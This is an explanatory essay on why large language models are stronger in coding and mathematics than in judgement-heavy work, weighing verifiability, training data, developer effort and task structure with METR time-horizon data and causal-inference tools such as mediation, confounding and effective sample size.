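# Identifying the causes of uneven AI capability across domains

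## The uneven pattern and the explanations offered for it

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do some kinds of work far better than others. They can restructure a large codebase without help and solve hard mathematics problems. They are weaker at choosing a research direction, judging a philosophical argument or giving business advice. Researchers call this profile "jagged" and have proposed several explanations: answers in coding and mathematics are easy to check, those fields supply plentiful training data, developers put the most training effort into them, and the tasks themselves may suit the way these models work.

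Which of these explanations is right matters in practice. Suppose a company wants models to draft contracts as well as they write code. It should look for a better way to score contracts if the gap comes from ease of checking, but spend more on contracts with its existing scoring methods if the gap comes from developers' effort. A domain here is a family of tasks that share skills, data and ways of judging answers, so competition mathematics and legal drafting are different domains.

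### The pattern in late 2026

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times people completing a large suite of tasks, then gives models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model has a 50% success rate. A stricter version uses 80% and gives a shorter horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year.

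METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR treats the human completion time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on a handful of attempts or, where nobody succeeded, on an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, which could not be tested without more of METR's data.

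METR's update also found weaker results on tasks that need judgement and offer no clear, fast feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The article reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluation designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are hard to reconcile, but the grades suggest that models are behind on this task and improving. A theory of the pattern therefore has to explain why models lag, and perhaps why they improve more slowly, but not a lack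 of progress.

Evidence from inside the companies supports this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, whose tasks are easier and simpler to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam found that, at 80% success, the horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores was 33 times the one OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times the one Google recorded in its own.

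An older result looks similar. OpenAI launched a science benchmark called FrontierScience in December 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* gives the scores of GPT-5.2, then a leading model: 77% on olympiad-style questions and 25% on open-ended research tasks. The 52-point gap can't all be attributed to open-endedness, because a research task is usually harder than an olympiad question as well as harder to mark. Office work also differs from a benchmark in many ways at once, since instructions are vague, much of the context is unwritten, and goals shift. The pattern is real, but it is much less clear which property of these tasks makes models do worse on them.

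### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

Most of the explanations lean on one training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, gives a plain account of it. A language model starts out by learning to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing, a form of imitation. RLVR comes afterwards and works differently:

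1. The model receives a problem and produces several attempts, each a stretch of written reasoning that ends in an answer.
2. A verifier scores each attempt. The verifier can be a program, another model or a person. For code it might run a set of tests; for mathematics it might compare the answer with a key, or pass a proof to a proof checker.
3. The training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
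4. The cycle repeats over a great many problems.

No one shows the model a good solution at any point in this loop. The score is the model's only information about what counts as good, so the verifier limits what the model can learn. If the verifier passes wrong answers, training makes them more common. If it is slow or expensive, training stalls for lack of scores. Toner points out that with human graders, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay people to check. With automatic grading, computing power becomes the main limit, and the large developers have a lot of it.

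The method also needs some attempts to succeed. A common version compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Each success then counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25, so training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. If all 16 fail (or all 16 succeed), every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. When each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in 16 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^16, which is about 81% when *p* is one in ten and under 2% when *p* is one in a thousand.

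RLVR therefore works best on abilities that earlier training has already given the model in at least a weak form. Partial credit helps, for instance when the verifier counts how many tests a program passes. A preliminary round of imitation also helps. Toner notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek got its best results with its R1 model by first having it copy thousands of examples of long reasoning.

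A verifier is also useful after training, because a model can attempt a question repeatedly and keep the answer that passes the check. Toner gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a famously difficult benchmark, by making 1,024 attempts at each problem and selecting one by a method that OpenAI did not disclose. Some of the lead in checkable domains may therefore come from checking answers during use, in addition to anything the model learned in training.

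### The explanations in their strongest form

Verifiability is how easily, quickly and accurately someone can judge whether a proposed answer is right. The AI researcher Jason Wei makes the best-known case for its importance in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much harder to do than to check. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He splits verifiability into five properties, including speed and low noise. He reasons that anyone who can verify solutions can build an environment for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and that a network learns most when it can take many steps with a strong signal in each.

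This claim is more careful than the popular one that AI does well where questions have a right answer. Toner distinguishes between having a right answer and being easy to check. Whether a chemical reaction will produce a particular substance has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem that must meet a list of formal constraints has no single right answer, yet anyone can quickly check whether it meets them. According to verifier's law, AI should therefore do better on the poem. People can also make a task easier to verify by doing some of the checking work in advance. Wei's examples are the answer key to a mathematics contest and a thorough set of tests for a program.

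Wei's evidence is weaker than the mechanism he proposes. He observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have so far solved most of them, but also that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. If nearly every popular benchmark is easy to verify, then nearly every solved one will be too, whatever the reason models solved it. The law also describes only how easy training would be, and someone still has to do the training.

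The explanation based on data starts earlier in training, when a model learns by imitating text. Programmers have published a huge amount of code, much of it alongside tests, bug reports and corrections, and mathematics has textbooks and worked solutions. Abundant data of this kind teaches the skill directly and raises the model's initial success rate enough for RLVR to start working. Toner cites earlier research in which adding code to a model's initial training improved its performance on reasoning problems unrelated to code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, believes that chess improved between two GPT models because someone added chess games to the training data.

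The volume of data cannot fully explain the pattern, though. The web contains far more ordinary prose than code or proofs, yet persuasive writing is not the area where models have advanced most. The explanation works only if "abundant data" means data of the right kind, such as problems with solutions known to be correct, which partly assumes that someone could check those solutions.

Training effort is what a developer spends on a domain in training tasks, computing power, curated data and staff time. On this account, models are good at what developers chose to train them on, and developers made that choice with money in mind. Coding tools sell, and AI companies employ many programmers who can tell good code from bad. *How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's graph "measures exactly what the labs are focusing on". The suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered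 most, so one or two extra successes would have noticeably lengthened a model's time horizon. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI had openly said that it was targeting those skills. METR has since added tasks, which weakens the objection about small numbers but doesn't address the objection that the graph measures what labs focus on.

However, we still need to explain why developers put more effort into some domains than others. Toner grants that prestige, revenue and in-house expertise all draw developers to mathematics and code, but she thinks the main reason is that work in these domains can be graded at scale. If she is right, verifiability improves capability partly by attracting effort, so the two explanations conflict less than they appear to.

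The last explanation is the structure of the tasks. Proofs and programs are made of symbols, and most of what matters about them is written down. Long problems can be broken into short ones, which suits step-by-step reasoning. Toner lists such reasoning among the reasons models lead in mathematics and code. Choosing a research direction, by contrast, depends on much that nobody has written down, and the result may not arrive for years. In its strong form, this explanation predicts that models would lead in coding and mathematics even if developers had spread their effort evenly and could grade every domain equally well. It is also the hardest explanation to isolate, because the features that let a reasoner split a proof into steps are mostly the same ones that let a checker verify it line by line.

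Few people who work on these systems hold only one of these views, and Karpathy's own position has two parts. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes an earlier essay in which he tied automation to verifiability. On stage in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he said that jaggedness seemed to come from "some kind of combination" of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. He argued that developers build more training environments where the economic value is high, and that they have probably left out many checkable tasks because the skill is not very useful.

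His favourite puzzle illustrates the second part. In it, someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and must decide whether to drive or walk. The leading models of the time advised walking, although they could rework a codebase of 100,000 lines. A lack of interest among developers might explain this failure. Difficulty in checking the answer can hardly explain it, because any adult can do so at a glance.

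Karpathy's formula of verifiability "plus" caring doesn't specify whether a domain needs both before AI capability in it rises quickly, or whether each helps without the other. AI companies have strong reasons to want models with the research judgement to choose good experiments, but METR's results suggest that models are still behind at this work. Research judgement looks like a skill that companies care about but can't easily verify, and they seem to have had little success with it. However, companies may want a skill without spending heavily to train it, and outsiders see little of the spending.

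### Whether hard-to-check skills follow the same curve

If AI judgement lags behind other skills but is improving, the speed of that improvement matters. In June 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disagreed about it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described hard-to-check skills as improving along the same curve as other skills, and Ord questioned whether they do.

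Some of the essay's most striking results do not help settle the dispute. Models scored about 20% on CORE-Bench in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later, and METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. But CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm its results, so the right answer is already in print. METR's older suite was also weighted towards tasks that a computer can score. Both sides would expect rapid progress on either. Anthropic itself acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and uses evidence from inside the company instead.

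"The same curve" is easiest to test if it means the same rate of growth after a delay. Naam estimates that extrapolated and actual horizons at OpenAI differ by a factor of 33, which is about five doublings, or a delay of some 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Under Anthropic's view the delay should stay roughly constant, while a delay that keeps lengthening would support Ord's doubt. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This is weak evidence for Ord, because four months is a short period, one side of the comparison is itself an extrapolation, and real office work differs from METR's tasks in other ways besides how easy it is to check.

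Even a clear result would not identify the cause, because hard-to-check skills could keep pace for three reasons that would all produce the same upward trend. Developers could have found ways to score those skills, for example by using one model to grade another. Training on one domain could have changed capability in another, which is called spillover. Toner saw some spillover in 2025, when models trained mostly on mathematics and code seemed to have learned to notice a mistake and go back, a habit that helps in almost any domain. Or developers could have begun to spend more on hard-to-check skills.

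### Why strong coding and mathematics cannot settle it

Models' strength in coding and mathematics does little to favour any one of the four explanations, because all of them predict it. Tests and answer keys make the work easy to check (verifiability), programmers and mathematicians have published huge amounts of worked material (data), developers have committed money and staff to both domains and staked their reputations on them (effort), and both kinds of work split neatly into written steps (structure). Measuring the coding trend more precisely than METR has would not change this.

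The problem is one of identification, or whether the available data, however plentiful, could single out one causal explanation from its rivals. Suppose that a domain's capability score equals *a* times its verifiability plus *b* times the training effort it receives, and that verifiability and effort are equal to each other in every domain studied. The scores then reveal only the sum of *a* and *b*. If the sum is 2, verifiability might account for the whole effect (*a* = 2, *b* = 0), effort might (*a* = 0, *b* = 2), or they might contribute equally (*a* = 1, *b* = 1). Data from a thousand more domains of the same sort would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not help separate *a* from *b*, whereas data from one domain with high verifiability and low effort would.

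## Stating the causal question precisely

Data from a domain with high verifiability and low effort would help only someone who had already decided what *a* stands for. Two analysts could agree on every fact about AI and still give opposite answers to "Does verifiability explain the gap?" because people use that question to ask different things. They may be asking how good models are now, how fast they are improving, what a better checker would do if developers kept spending as before, or what it would do once developers had responded to it. "Verifiability" also covers several properties that can change separately.

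### Level and rate of change

In an essay on automation, Karpathy writes that verifiable tasks "progress rapidly" while many others lag, which is a claim about speed. Wei's verifier's law is about how easy training would be. But people who cite either one often want to explain current ability, such as why models are better at coding today than at business strategy.

AI can be much less capable in one domain than in another yet improve at a similar pace in both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from published scores on existing benchmarks. In early 2025, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were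 growing at a similar pace, about two years behind. For Tesla's self-driving system, which the paper handled separately, the horizon took about 20 months to double.

So computer use lagged in level but not in rate of improvement, while self-driving lagged in rate. The cause of the computer-use gap must therefore have acted earlier or be a constant handicap, rather than something that slows progress today. One candidate METR mentions is inaccurate mouse clicks, which accounted for 75% of failures on one of the two computer-use benchmarks, according to its creators. That has little to do with how easily anyone can check the result. METR also points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to score, so similar growth rates across benchmarks are little evidence about domains where scoring is slow or expensive.

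Whether the gap between two domains is widening also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose one domain has a time horizon of 100 minutes and another has a horizon of 2 minutes, and both horizons double every four months. After a year, they are 800 and 16 minutes. The difference has grown from 98 minutes to 784, but the first horizon is still 50 times the second.

### Direct and total effects

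Suppose someone releases a free program that scores draft contracts as reliably as a senior lawyer. The *direct effect* is how models' drafting would change if every developer kept its spending on contracts the same. The *total effect* also includes any further change that results when developers move money and staff into contracts because training on them is now cheap.

The direct and total effects can even have opposite signs. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill could directly cause clots and still reduce their total number. Both effects are real, and the choice between them depends on the question. A doctor who wants to know what the drug does to the body needs the direct effect, while a health ministry counting clots needs the total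 effect.

The same holds for AI. A manager with a fixed budget who is deciding whether to build a better contract checker wants the direct effect. A forecaster who wants to know how good models will be at contracts three years after such a checker appears wants the total effect. Pearl observes that the pill's direct effect carries over to other populations better than its total effect, because it does not depend on how likely the women in a particular population are to become pregnant. Similarly, an estimate of verifiability's total effect depends on how a few companies spent their money over a few years, and it could go out of date if their investors' priorities change.

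When effort is held fixed, the measured effect can depend on the level chosen. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, which works only alongside aspirin. If the patient's aspirin stays at its untreated level, which is zero, the drug does nothing. Pearl calls this the *natural* direct effect. If a doctor sets the aspirin at some higher level, the drug works, and that is a *controlled* direct effect. In our case, the verifier corresponds to the drug and training effort to the aspirin. A perfect verifier adds nothing through training in a domain where nobody trains models, but it might add a great deal if that domain had coding's budget.

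### The causal diagram

An arrow in a causal diagram means that changing the first factor would change the second. Five factors are enough to start with: verifiability, data, economic value, effort and capability.

Verifiability, data and effort each affect capability directly. A model learns more from each attempt when the attempt can be scored reliably, data gives it examples to imitate, and more effort allows more attempts. Economic value affects capability only indirectly. A model does not get better at contracts merely because contracts are worth money, but higher value attracts more effort and probably leads to more data, since people write more about work that pays.

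Verifiability affects effort, if Toner is right that developers favour work they can grade at scale. It also affects data, because a developer with a checker can generate thousands of solutions and keep the correct ones. Effort affects data, since companies pay experts for worked examples, and it affects verifiability, since companies pay for tests and answer keys. Task structure, the remaining explanation, directly affects both verifiability and capability, and it affects effort and data through verifiability.

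The diagram contains a loop because arrows run in both directions between verifiability and effort. Giving each factor a date removes the loop. Effort in 2024 produces tests that make a task more verifiable in 2025, which attracts more effort in 2026. The diagram also needs an arrow from capability to later effort, because developers invest where training already works.

### What controlling for effort removes

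Effort therefore has two roles in the diagram. It is a *mediator* when easy checking attracts spending, because verifiability then affects capability partly through effort. It is a *confounder* when earlier spending both built the tests and trained the model, because effort then influences both verifiability and capability, creating a misleading association between them.

The standard advice on whether to control for effort depends on whether it is a confounder or a mediator. Controlling for effort means comparing domains that received the same amount of it, or making an equivalent adjustment in a regression. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for researchers in physics education, recommends controlling for confounders, because they produce associations that are not causal, but not for mediators, because controlling for them blocks part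 of the mechanism under study.

For example, suppose that capability equals verifiability plus three times effort, and that effort is about twice verifiability in every domain, with a little independent variation. A plot of capability against verifiability will have a slope of about 7, because verifiability contributes 1 and the effort that accompanies it contributes 2 × 3 = 6. Controlling for effort reduces the slope to 1.

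If verifiability attracted the effort, the total effect is 7, and controlling for effort removes six-sevenths of it. If earlier effort created the verifiability, only 1 of the 7 is due to verifiability, and 1 is both the direct and the total effect. The spreadsheet would look almost the same in both cases, so an analyst can't use regression output to determine which caused the other.

Controlling for effort can mislead even an analyst who wants only the direct effect. Among domains that received equal effort, the hard-to-check ones must have attracted it for some other reason, often high economic value. If economic value also brings better data, the hard-to-check domains in this comparison will have unusually good data, and verifiability will look less important than it is. Statisticians call this *collider bias*. In this diagram, controlling for data as well would remove the bias, but it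 would also remove any effect verifiability has through data.

Over several years, effort can be both a mediator and a confounder. *Enhancing causal inference in population-based neuroimaging data in children and adolescents* describes the same problem in medicine, where early drinking may lead to cannabis use, which may then affect both later drinking and the brain. Ignoring cannabis leaves the effect of alcohol confounded, but adjusting for it in an ordinary regression removes the part of early drinking's effect that passes through cannabis. Capability can also play both roles, since an earlier outcome may both lead to a later outcome and influence the later exposure (*Causal inference based on counterfactuals*).

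Techniques called g-methods deal with this. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, they account for how such a factor was actually distributed in the population and over time, instead of holding it constant. One of them, g-computation, fits a model to the data and uses it to predict each case's outcome with and without the exposure. Its estimates are only as good as the fitted model. Applying it to AI would require a record of effort by domain and year.

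A regression designed to isolate the effect of verifiability, with effort as a control, does not also estimate the effect of effort. *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis* (2020) explains that a control variable can remove bias from the estimate of interest even when its own coefficient has no causal interpretation. If the regression leaves out data, for instance, effort's coefficient will include some of the effect that economic value has by bringing in better data. Comparing the two coefficients therefore can't establish that effort matters, say, three times as much as verifiability.

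### Which part of verifiability would change

An effect is always the effect of some change, and "make contracts as verifiable as code" doesn't yet describe one. Wei lists five properties:

1. **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. **Scale:** a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. **Low noise:** the result of the check closely follows the solution's real quality.
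5. **Continuous reward:** the check can rank many solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

A company that hires a thousand lawyers to grade contracts increases the scale of grading but not its speed. Using a language model instead increases both but probably adds noise. These changes may have different effects. Experiments that add errors to a verifier test only the fourth property, low noise. Benchmark scores also do little to separate the properties' effects, because by Wei's account nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four.

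"Hard to verify" also covers different kinds of task. *benchmarking real work* calls a task "fuzzy" if it is hard to evaluate, and distinguishes tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but whose success is hard to check. The second group needs to be divided further, because success can be hard to check for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Why checking is hard | Example | What would make it easier |
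|---|---|---|
| People disagree about the goal | Improving an essay | Agreed criteria |
| Each check is expensive | Speeding up a full-scale AI training run | Money, or a cheaper test that predicts the result |
| The answer arrives late | Whether a new diet improves health | Waiting, or an early indicator |
| Mistakes are easy to hide | Showing that a program has no security holes | A proof or an exhaustive search |
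| The developer can check but the model cannot | A problem with a private answer key | Giving the model a test to run as it works |

Anyone who says that AI will stay weak at hard-to-verify work should say which row they mean. Money can fairly directly solve the problem in the second row, but it helps much less with the first, because the people paying for the grading would still disagree about the grades.

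The last row matters more than it may seem to. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering (SWE) from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how models benefit from checks that are easy and need few resources, both in training and while they work. The model writes a set of tests, runs its program against them, fixes what fails and repeats, so it can usually correct a bad decision. The post's author guesses that the gap between tasks the model can check and tasks only the developer can check is much larger than the gap between tasks only the developer can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

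If so, an experiment that changed only the verifier used in training would leave a good part of the coding lead unexplained. The post puts the 50% time horizon on these software tasks at around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite. That factor doesn't isolate the effect of verifiability, because the tasks also need few new ideas. Many can also be split into small pieces, an advantage that comes from the structure of the task as much as from its checks. Someone rebuilding an existing program can work on one failing test at a time, and a large team of people who each knew little about the project could probably make progress the same way.

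### Verifiability that people build

People have to make Wei's answer keys and test suites, which can take a lot of work. *90% of human expertise is not verifiable*, a blog post from a company that works on training tasks for AI developers, reports that one expert may spend 30 to 40 hours on a single task, including designing its verifier, and that the whole process can take four weeks. The company has a commercial interest in the difficulty of this work, so these numbers are better read as an illustration than as an industry average.

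In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) advise investors to fund this kind of construction, which "turns the unmeasured into the verifiable". They also expect AI itself to keep enlarging the range of things people can measure. Their model is theoretical and does not estimate how quickly this happens. But if they are even roughly right, an analyst who rates domains by how verifiable they are in 2026 is partly rating how much people have already spent on them.

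Not all of that spending came from AI developers. Programmers wrote automated tests for their own purposes long before language models could use them. An analyst could try to rate domains by how easy they were to check at some date before AI developers began investing, say 2019. Current effort could not have affected how checkable a domain was then, which removes one source of confounding. Using this rating also changes the question to what effect a domain's initial checkability had, including through any later investment in better checks that it led to.

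Verifiability also depends on the model. If none of a model's attempts at a piece of software meets any of the twenty requirements on a checklist, every attempt gets the same score, and the task looks impossible to train on. Once attempts meet between three and twelve requirements, the same checklist ranks them well. But better attempts can also be harder to check, because their mistakes are subtler.

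When training compares pass-or-fail scores with a group average, a model learns only from problems where some attempts succeed and others fail. This is consistent with the vendor's report that developers usually want tasks a model completes in one to seven of ten runs. In one data-science project, about 70% of tasks needed adjusting to fit the required range. A task can therefore become suitable for training because models have improved, without any change to its verifier.

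### When the causes multiply

If capability is a weighted sum of verifiability and effort, each makes a separate contribution, and the only difficulty is measuring it. But the training loop suggests that the two multiply, because a model learns nothing from a verifier that has no training budget, or from attempts that nobody can score. We can therefore suppose that capability equals verifiability times effort, and compare two invented domains.

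| | Verifiability | Effort | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 0.9 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Domain B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| B with A's verifiability | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| B with A's effort | 0.3 | 10 | 3.0 |

The gap between A and B is 8.4. Raising only B's verifiability to A's level adds 1.2, and raising only its effort adds 2.4, which leaves 4.8 unaccounted for. That remainder is the *interaction*, the difference in verifiability multiplied by the difference in effort (0.6 × 8). It appears only when both change, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

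The share of the gap that verifiability explains depends on which domain we start from. Raising B's verifiability to A's level increases capability by 1.2, which is 14% of the 8.4 gap. Lowering A's verifiability to B's 0.3 reduces capability by 6.0, or 71% of the gap. For effort, the corresponding figures are 29% and 86%. An analyst who starts from B can therefore truthfully report that neither factor explains even a third of the gap, while one who starts from A can report that each explains most of it.

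Averaging over the two starting points gives 43% for verifiability and 57% for effort. This splits the interaction equally between the two, which is a convention rather than a finding about the domains.

Changing the scale has a larger effect, because it can make the interaction disappear. A's capability is 15 times B's, and 15 is 3 (the ratio of their verifiability) times 5 (the ratio of their effort). In doublings, the unit METR uses for time horizons, the gap is about 3.9, of which verifiability accounts for 1.6 and effort for the remaining 2.3. An analyst who works with horizons in doublings could therefore find no interaction where one who works in hours finds a large one, and neither would be wrong. But the gap adds up exactly in doublings only because the invented rule is pure multiplication, and doublings make no sense for a measure such as a percentage score, where going from 1%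 to 2% is not comparable to going from 50% to 100%.

The direction of the causal arrows matters at least as much as the arithmetic. If B gets little effort only because it is hard to check, raising its verifiability to 0.9 would eventually raise its effort to 10, and the total effect would be 8.4, the entire gap. If economic value alone determines effort, the same improvement would leave B's effort at 2, and the total effect would be 1.2. The same four numbers are therefore consistent with verifiability explaining either all of the gap or a seventh of it.

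When a cause and its mediator interact, statisticians have a standard way to divide the total effect into four parts. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas, and *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* describes each part in words. If verifiability fully determines effort, then 1.2 of the 8.4 is a direct effect, due to neither mediation nor interaction, 2.4 is due to mediation only, and 4.8 is due to both. The fourth part, due to interaction only, is zero if the reference level is B's existing effort of 2. If the reference level is zero effort, the 1.2 moves into the interaction-only part and the direct effect becomes zero.

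Epidemiologists faced the same difficulty when they asked what fraction of the heart benefit of quitting smoking comes through a route other than blood pressure. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes how Robins and Greenland made the question precise in 1992. They imagined that people quit smoking while their blood pressure stayed as it would have been had they continued, and divided the effect of quitting under that condition by the total effect. If verifiability fully determines effort, their fraction for domain B is one seventh. The other six-sevenths passes through effort, but most of it would vanish if verifiability did not also make the effort productive.

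"Verifiability explains most of the gap" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies which property of verifiability changes, from what starting point, what scale measures the gap, and whether developers' effort can change in response. A usable version might read, "If developers could score contracts as quickly and accurately as code, and kept their spending on contracts at today's level for two years, the gap in time horizon would shrink by one doubling." Someone who attributes the gap to effort instead could name a result that would refute this claim.

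## Counting how many independent domains there are

Testing a claim about what causes uneven capability requires comparing domains, and there are far fewer domains than benchmarks. Researchers have published hundreds of benchmarks, but many test similar skills on the same models. Ten coding benchmarks, for example, may all measure nearly the same thing.

The count also depends on how finely someone divides human abilities. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares several lists. Theories of human cognition have ten to twenty top-level abilities, the American occupational database O*NET has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart ESCO has about 14,000 skills. The ESCO list is roughly a thousand times as long as the first, but it doesn't provide a thousand times as much evidence, because whatever makes models good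 at drafting leases probably makes them good at drafting employment contracts too.

Treating related tests as separate domains distorts even a simple description of how uneven a model's capabilities are. Morris and colleagues measure a model's jaggedness as the standard deviation of its scores across tasks, with each score expressed relative to human scores. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics test and 1.02 below it on a visual reasoning test, so its jaggedness is 1.5. If there were nine mathematics tests with that result and one visual reasoning test, the same model's jaggedness would be 0.9.

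### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the correlated cases in hand. Suppose there are *n* benchmarks in domains of *m* benchmarks each, with a correlation of *r* between benchmarks in the same domain and none between domains. The effective sample size is then

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *m* independent scores divides the variance by *m*. When the scores are correlated, some of their errors are in the same direction and don't cancel, so the variance of the average is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the scores were independent. If *r* is zero, every benchmark counts as one independent case. If *r* is one, the formula reduces to *n*/*m*, the number of domains.

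Take 60 benchmarks in six domains of ten, with a correlation of 0.8 within domains. The denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, and 60 divided by 8.2 is 7.3. The 60 benchmarks carry about as much information as seven independent ones. With other correlations, six domains give these effective sample sizes:

| Correlation within domains | 60 benchmarks | 600 benchmarks | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21.4 | 28.8 | 30 |
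| 0.5 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If benchmarks in the same domain have a correlation of 0.8, writing 540 more in the same six domains adds the equivalent of less than a fifth of an independent case, while a single benchmark from a seventh, unrelated domain would add about one.

The correlation in this formula is how similar benchmarks from the same domain are in the outcome under study, such as the length of models' time horizons, after controlling for the supposed cause. The formula assumes that the supposed cause has the same value throughout a domain. If some coding tasks are much easier to check than others, a set of coding benchmarks contains more information about verifiability than the formula implies.

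Even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. In 1990 the economist Brent Moulton examined a regression of American workers' earnings on characteristics of the states they lived in. The data covered 18,946 workers, or about 387 per state, and the unexplained part of their earnings had a correlation of only 0.032 within states, which makes the denominator about 13. For questions about states, the workers provided as much information as some 1,400 independent people. A standard error that ignored the grouping would be between three and four times too small, so a state characteristic unrelated to earnings could easily look significant. Verifiability creates much the same problem for benchmarks, because an analyst usually assigns one value to a whole domain.

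### What six domains can show

Suppose models are tested in six independent domains, three easy to check and three hard, and they do better in every easy domain than in any hard one. If ease of checking made no difference, any three of the six would be equally likely to rank in the top three. There are 20 ways to choose three from six, so chance alone would produce this result one time in 20, a one-sided p-value of 0.05. No result from these six domains could give a smaller one. A two-sided test, which also counts the opposite result, gives 0.10. If only one hard domain ranks above the weakest easy one, the one-sided p-value also doubles to 0.10.

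For the probability of a result arising by luck to fall below one in 100, the analyst needs at least nine domains, split five and four, and again a perfect result, which would occur by luck one time in 126. Even then, the analyst has ruled out only luck, not rival explanations such as training effort.

Economists' methods for analyzing data with few groups do not make up for having so few domains. Stephen Donald and Kevin Lang (2007) recommended averaging within each group and treating the averages as the data. With six domains in two sets of three, the gap between the sets must be 2.78 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, compared with 1.96 times in a large sample. This test can produce smaller p-values than counting rankings, but only by assuming that domain averages follow a bell curve, which six domains are too few to confirm.

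Many analysts instead run the regression on individual scores and correct the standard errors for grouping. Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller (2008) pointed out that the usual correction assumes many groups. With five to thirty groups, it can produce too many false positives, for instance 10% of the time when the test's intended rate is 5%. They proposed a bootstrap, which simulates new data sets under the assumption of no effect. A common version randomly keeps or flips the signs of all the residuals (the parts of the scores that the regression doesn't explain) in a group together. Six groups therefore allow only 64 combinations of signs, however many benchmarks each group contains.

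### Galton's problem

The effective sample size formula assumes that domains are independent. Anthropologists faced the same problem with societies in the nineteenth century. In 1888 Edward Tylor used data on roughly 350 peoples to argue that certain customs of marriage and descent occurred together more often than expected by chance. Francis Galton asked how many of the 350 were independent cases, since peoples might have copied a custom from their neighbours or inherited it from common ancestors. This became known as *Galton's problem*. One remedy is to choose cases that are far apart. In 1969 George Murdock and Douglas White published a standard sample of 186 societies, with one from each group of closely related cultures.

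AI domains are related in similar ways. The scores in all of them usually come from the same model, and a developer that finds a training method that works in mathematics can apply it to coding within months. Krakauer (2026) adds in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, design each model to improve on the previous ones and optimise for known benchmarks.

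Some of these links do little harm to a comparison. For example, a better base model that raises every domain equally leaves the gaps between domains unchanged. Links between domains on the same side of the comparison are the harmful ones. Suppose the three easy-to-check domains are coding, competition mathematics and science questions, and models are strong in all three because developers used one training recipe for them. The three are then closer to a single case, so the analyst is in effect comparing one domain with three, and chance would produce a perfect result one time in four instead of one in 20.

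Murdock and White could pick 186 well-separated societies because thousands existed. AI analysts have far less choice, since a handful of companies build all the leading models.

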